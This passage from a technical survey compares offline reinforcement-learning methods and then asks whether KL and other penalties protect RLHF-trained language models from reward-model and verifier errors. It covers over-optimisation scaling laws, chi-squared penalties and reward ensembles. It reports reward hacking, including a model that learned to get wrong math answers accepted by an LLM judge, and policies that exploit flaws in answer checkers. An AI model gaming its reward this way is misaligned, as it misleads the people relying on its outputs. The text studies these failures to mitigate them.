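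All these policies still choose among actions in recorded states, and can end up in unfamiliar states after deployment. To address this, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) lowered the values of unfamiliar states instead of unfamiliar actions in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They reported better results than CQL on D4RL, another sign that CQL's early lead did not last.

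The ranking changes again when the agent continues to learn online. On the maze tasks, Tarasov and colleagues report that ReBRAC's average rose from 75.7 to 85.2, while Cal-QL, a version of CQL designed for online fine-tuning, rose from 53.0 to 97.3. On four robot-hand tasks, ReBRAC rose from 24.0 to 100.1 and Cal-QL learned nothing. Although ReBRAC's maze average rose, its score on one of the large mazes fell from 47.0 to 39.5, and TD3+BC's score on the same maze fell from 21.5 to almost zero.

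### How much of the ranking comes from tuning?

Tuning can produce a false ranking. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty appeared worse than MMD when it used settings tuned for MMD, but the difference disappeared when each was tuned separately. They chose the settings by running the trained policies in the simulator, which someone with only recorded data cannot do. Picking the policy with the highest estimated value instead did not work, because the estimates predicted actual returns poorly.

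Tarasov and colleagues tuned ReBRAC with four random seeds and reported results for ten new ones. This prevents a lucky seed from determining the settings, but the tuning still requires the simulator. They also calculated the expected result when a user can try only a few policies with randomly chosen settings. With one policy, IQL beat ReBRAC on the moving-robot tasks, 65.0 to 62.0, and on the robot-hand tasks, 53.1 to 44.1. ReBRAC led on all three groups of tasks once the user could try three policies.

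Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, count these trials. For each method and dataset, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn from a fixed range. They then repeatedly drew eight of these policies and let a bandit algorithm choose among them, using the return from one episode at a time. None of the ten methods did well on all nine datasets. For at least some number of trials, ReBRAC was best on five datasets and IQL on four. They left CQL out of their combined algorithm because its performance did not justify its complexity.

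They also combined the two strongest methods in TD3-AWR, which keeps ReBRAC's structure but gives each recorded action a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated advantage, so it mainly imitates actions that seem better than average. TD3-AWR beat ReBRAC for every number of trials on six of the nine datasets and lost for every number of trials on one. Among these methods, the best recent results come from policy constraints that also use the estimated advantages. The weight does not depend on how precise those estimates are, so we can't tell from these results whether accounting for estimation error helps.

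Running more trials did not always lead to choosing a better policy. On one dataset for a hopping robot, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than others but occasionally had an exceptionally good episode. The chance of choosing one of these policies increased over the first few trials, so a user who runs a handful of trials could end up with a worse policy than one who runs fewer.

Newer studies still tune with trial runs. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reuses ReBRAC's best published settings for all but one group of tasks. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ReBRAC with other methods on a newer benchmark, OGBench, and chooses settings by performance at the end of a million steps of online learning. Choosing settings this way is reasonable for comparing how well agents eventually perform, but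 it favours settings that recover from an early drop in performance over settings that avoid one.

### Too few runs to see a rare collapse

Average returns can rank methods correctly and still hide the drops in performance that safe policy improvement is meant to prevent. On one of the large mazes, ReBRAC averaged 60.4 with a standard deviation of 26 across ten seeds, so some of its policies must have scored much lower than the average. Readers cannot tell from the published average how many scored lower than the policy that collected the data.

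Wexler and colleagues come closer to answering this question because they report the lowest return during training and the average size of the worst outcomes, but they show the initial fall with only four seeds. If one run in 20 collapses, there is an 81% chance that none of four runs will collapse, and a 60% chance that none of ten will. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse, and many more to tell whether one method collapses half as often as another. The tabular tests of SPIBB could measure the worst 1% of outcomes because each setting had 100,000 trials. None of the comparisons on Atari games or simulated robots described here has close to that many.

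## Does a KL penalty protect language models from reward-model errors?

Developers often fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and the developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that get higher scores from the reward model. A KL penalty discourages the language model from moving far from the reference model, which is the model it started as. In reinforcement-learning terms, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the reference model is the old policy β. The value error is the gap between a response's score and its true quality.

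### Two limits with different anchors

Training is meant to maximise the average of the score r̂, minus T · KL(new‖old). The exact solution is again the exponential update, π ∝ β · exp(r̂/T), with the score in place of the advantage.

In practice, the model approaches this solution in many small steps, usually with a method like PPO that clips the probability ratio. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a typical objective that contains both the clip and the penalty. The clip compares the new policy with the one that generated the latest batch, which changes during training, while the penalty compares it with a fixed reference model.

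This difference matters because the reward model usually stays fixed too, so new batches cannot correct its errors. Clipping therefore only delays the damage from those errors, while the reference penalty limits the policy's total change.

### When the score rises and quality falls

With too much training against a reward model, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. This is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for human judgments. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against each, and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of KL(new‖old), these curves fit the gain in gold score:

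- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)
- best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score: d · (a − b · d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. According to the formulas, the whole gain is gone when the KL divergence reaches 7.4 times (for reinforcement learning) or four times (for best-of-n) its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

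In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty made training settle closer to the reference model but did not change the gold score at any given distance, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on their settings, and they ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. PPO's limit on each step also slowed the drift from the reference model, and it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

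Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) solves the exponential formula for the score, which gives T · ln(π/β) plus a constant for each prompt. It then trains the language model directly to make these implied scores predict people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that quality can begin to decline before the model has seen all its training data once. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller gain.

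### How much movement can the data support?

A fixed KL budget ignores how much data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that includes both. They assume that the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain in quality is at most

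σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The data limit the gain because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The model cannot identify a good response outside this set. With p = 1%, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 1 million raises the largest useful KL budget from 3.0 to 9.9, but the maximum gain only from 2.5σ to 4.5σ.

The formula shows when more movement stops helping, but not when it starts to do harm. To show that the limit is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues use a reward model that scores each response by its expected quality given the data. Optimizing further against this model never lowers average quality, so the decline in real systems must come from reward models that make worse use of their data.

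In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which were used to train much smaller reward models. The highest gain grew roughly with the square root of ln M, as predicted. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but a curve in ln M itself explained 99.0%, so the data could not distinguish between them. The tests used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples, and have not yet been repeated with reinforcement learning or human judges.

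### A chi-squared penalty for poorly covered responses

When a rare response becomes more common, KL(new‖old) can be small even though the chi-squared divergence is very large. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes the KL penalty too weak when the preference data contain few examples of some responses.

To see why chi-squared works better, let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error over the reference model's responses, and let u be the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The apparent gain from an update exceeds the true gain by at most εu, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz bound as before. The bound covers the whole task here because the prompts do not depend on the policy.

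Now suppose the penalty is T · u² instead of T · KL(new‖old). The most that training can gain by exploiting errors, after paying the penalty, is

εu − Tu² ≤ ε²/(4T).

If training finds the exact maximum, the new policy is therefore at most ε²/(4T) worse than the reference model. Compared with any other policy, whose distance from the reference model is u*, it falls short by at most

εu* + Tu*² + ε²/(4T),

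which equals 2εu* at the best choice of T. A KL penalty gives no such guarantee.

Huang and colleagues prove a bound with the same structure. Their bound on the shortfall against a chosen policy is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is 1 plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent. But Huang and colleagues' bound also includes a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true rewards. This factor is about 22,000 for R = 5. The best T also depends on C, which nobody knows in advance.

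The χPO method changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. This amounts to a penalty of T times the sum of KL(new‖old) and half the chi-squared divergence.

One of their examples compares the KL penalty with the combined penalty. The reference model gives a safe response half the time and each of two rare responses 0.005% of the time. The true reward is 0.5 for the safe response, 1 for one of the rare responses, and 0 for everything else. A set of 10,000 comparisons has a 14% chance of including neither rare response, in which case the reward model may swap their scores. With the scores swapped, both penalties still work well at T = 0.11, where the model gives the safe response 98% of the time under KL and 94% under the combined penalty. At T = 0.05, the KL update gives the worthless rare response 69% of the time, while the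 combined penalty keeps it at 0.05%.

A carefully chosen temperature therefore rescues the KL update in this example. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that sometimes no temperature does. They also compared the two methods on summarising online posts, using a model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the summaries to a baseline:

| Temperature | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
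|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods perform about equally well at their best settings, but a bad setting does far less harm with χPO. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO stayed much closer to the reference model at the same temperature.

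### Rare responses with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case in which even a very small KL divergence offers no protection. The case requires a heavy-tailed score, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose a response scores above t with probability 1/t³ under the old policy, so only one response in 10¹⁸ scores above 1 million. If the new policy gives such responses one time in 100,000, its average score rises by about 15, while KL(new‖old) is only 0.0003. If the high scores are errors, true quality has barely changed. With an exponential tail, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 12.

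A chi-squared penalty would prevent this exploit, because the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million. But if the tail of the score distribution shrinks more slowly than 1/t², the score has infinite variance and the penalty fails in the same way.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets true quality grow without limit. Independence is a strong condition, and an average error of zero is not enough. Suppose the reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for ordinary ones. The highest scores then go to ordinary responses with large errors, so selecting for extreme scores does not improve quality.

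Measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest that real reward models are light-tailed. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, the scores were roughly normal. A search for inputs with extreme scores found only modest scores, on inputs the chat model would almost never produce. Producing the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so a catastrophic policy may still exist, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the declines Gao and colleagues saw have a different cause, namely that a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the response.

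### Lowering uncertain scores

An error-aware alternative is to train several reward models and trust a score less when they disagree. Three rules are common: use the average score, use the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

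adjusted score = −T · ln(average of exp(−r/T)),

where r is the score from each reward model. A large T gives the average and a T near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula is exactly μ − σ²/(2T). They use the KL penalty's temperature for T, so the deduction grows as the penalty weakens.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it 0. At T = 1, the exact formula gives 0.70 and the variance rule 0.71. At T = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.16, but the variance rule gives −0.09, which is below every model's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five, the estimate's typical relative error is 71%.

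Hahami and colleagues' contribution is theoretical. They cite experiments by Coste and colleagues in which the cautious rules reduced exploitation of the reward model, and similar results by Eisenstein and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models can share errors, which none of the three rules corrects.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that wrongly high scores often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change to the response would lose the score. They therefore penalise the squared length of the policy gradient. This steers training towards flatter regions without requiring an estimate of each response's error.

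In one test, a small model was trained on grade-school mathematics using the verdicts of another language model, which could see the correct answers. With ordinary training, it learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its true accuracy collapsed just as the gradient grew. The gradient penalty prevented this. Ackermann and colleagues also report higher win rates than with a KL penalty in training on human preferences. But their theory assumes continuous actions, and text is discrete. The penalty also offers no protection against a wrong score that is high over a broad, flat region.

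### Training on answers that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer, so training doesn't need a learned reward model. Developers now often omit the reference penalty in such training. Ackermann and colleagues say this is because the penalty slows learning and may not improve the result, and they name GLM-4.5 and Olmo as models trained without it. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets the penalty to zero. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites work in which plain PPO without a KL penalty kept improving reasoning at large scale.

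Removing the KL penalty makes sense if the checker is reliable. A learned reward model becomes less accurate as responses move away from its training data, but a correct checker stays correct however far the language model moves, so the penalty mainly prevents useful changes.

Real checkers, however, can misread the format of an answer, accept a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, or run too few tests on a program. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model, but not in which direction. The penalty keeps exploitation of these flaws rare only if it is rare in the reference model and the permitted divergence is small. If the reference model exploits a flaw in 0.1% of its responses, a policy that does so every time can have a KL divergence of only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. That is less than the 9.9 that Aouad and colleagues'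 formula would allow for a million comparisons.

Training can also stall when the checker is right. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question if all the answers receive the same reward. This happens more often as the answers become less varied. Clipping can reduce variety because a fixed range restricts rare tokens most. The wider limits in *DAPO* and in Li and colleagues' method can counter this loss, but the accuracy gains that Li and colleagues reported don't measure how many collapses a wider range prevents or causes.

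### Some reward errors do no harm

All the methods above treat reward errors as a danger. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors are harmless and that others speed up learning. They study a softmax policy that adjusts each response separately by following the exact gradient of the average score. The logit of a response, which is the number that the softmax turns into a probability, then changes at the rate

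π(response) · A(response),

where A is the response's score minus the current average.

A response that scores below the average therefore loses probability, and whether its score is slightly or far too low usually makes little difference, unless it is the best response. Errors on very rare responses also have little effect, because a response's probability changes at a rate proportional to that probability. In the exponential formula, a rare response with a large enough score can still end up with most of the probability, but the formula describes the end of training, whereas Shang and colleagues' bound covers a limited period. The longer the training, the rarer a response must be for errors in its score to have little effect.

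Reward-model errors can help when a mediocre response is much more common than the best one. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and the rest have a reward of −1. With correct scores, the mediocre response's logit initially grows about nine times as fast as the best one's. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response, and learning stalls because the gradient almost vanishes. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response as −1 prevents the policy from stalling there.

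Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. But the relative saving they can guarantee grows slowly, only about tripling when the best response becomes a million times rarer.

This weakens the case for uniform caution. Lowering a mediocre response's score may speed up learning, and correcting an error on a response that already scores below average may achieve nothing. But telling harmful errors from useful ones requires knowing how good each response is and how often the model gives it.

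Shang and colleagues used this idea to evaluate 13 reward models. Their measure ignores a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the language model's average. It usually predicted improvement after training better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

They also tested whether to reward partly correct responses. A 1.7-billion-parameter model had to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the training gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model found one instruction much easier at the start, half points could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward taught it both. In other such cases, half points taught it both quickly, even where the stricter reward failed.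 When the two instructions were about equally easy, both versions tended to work well.
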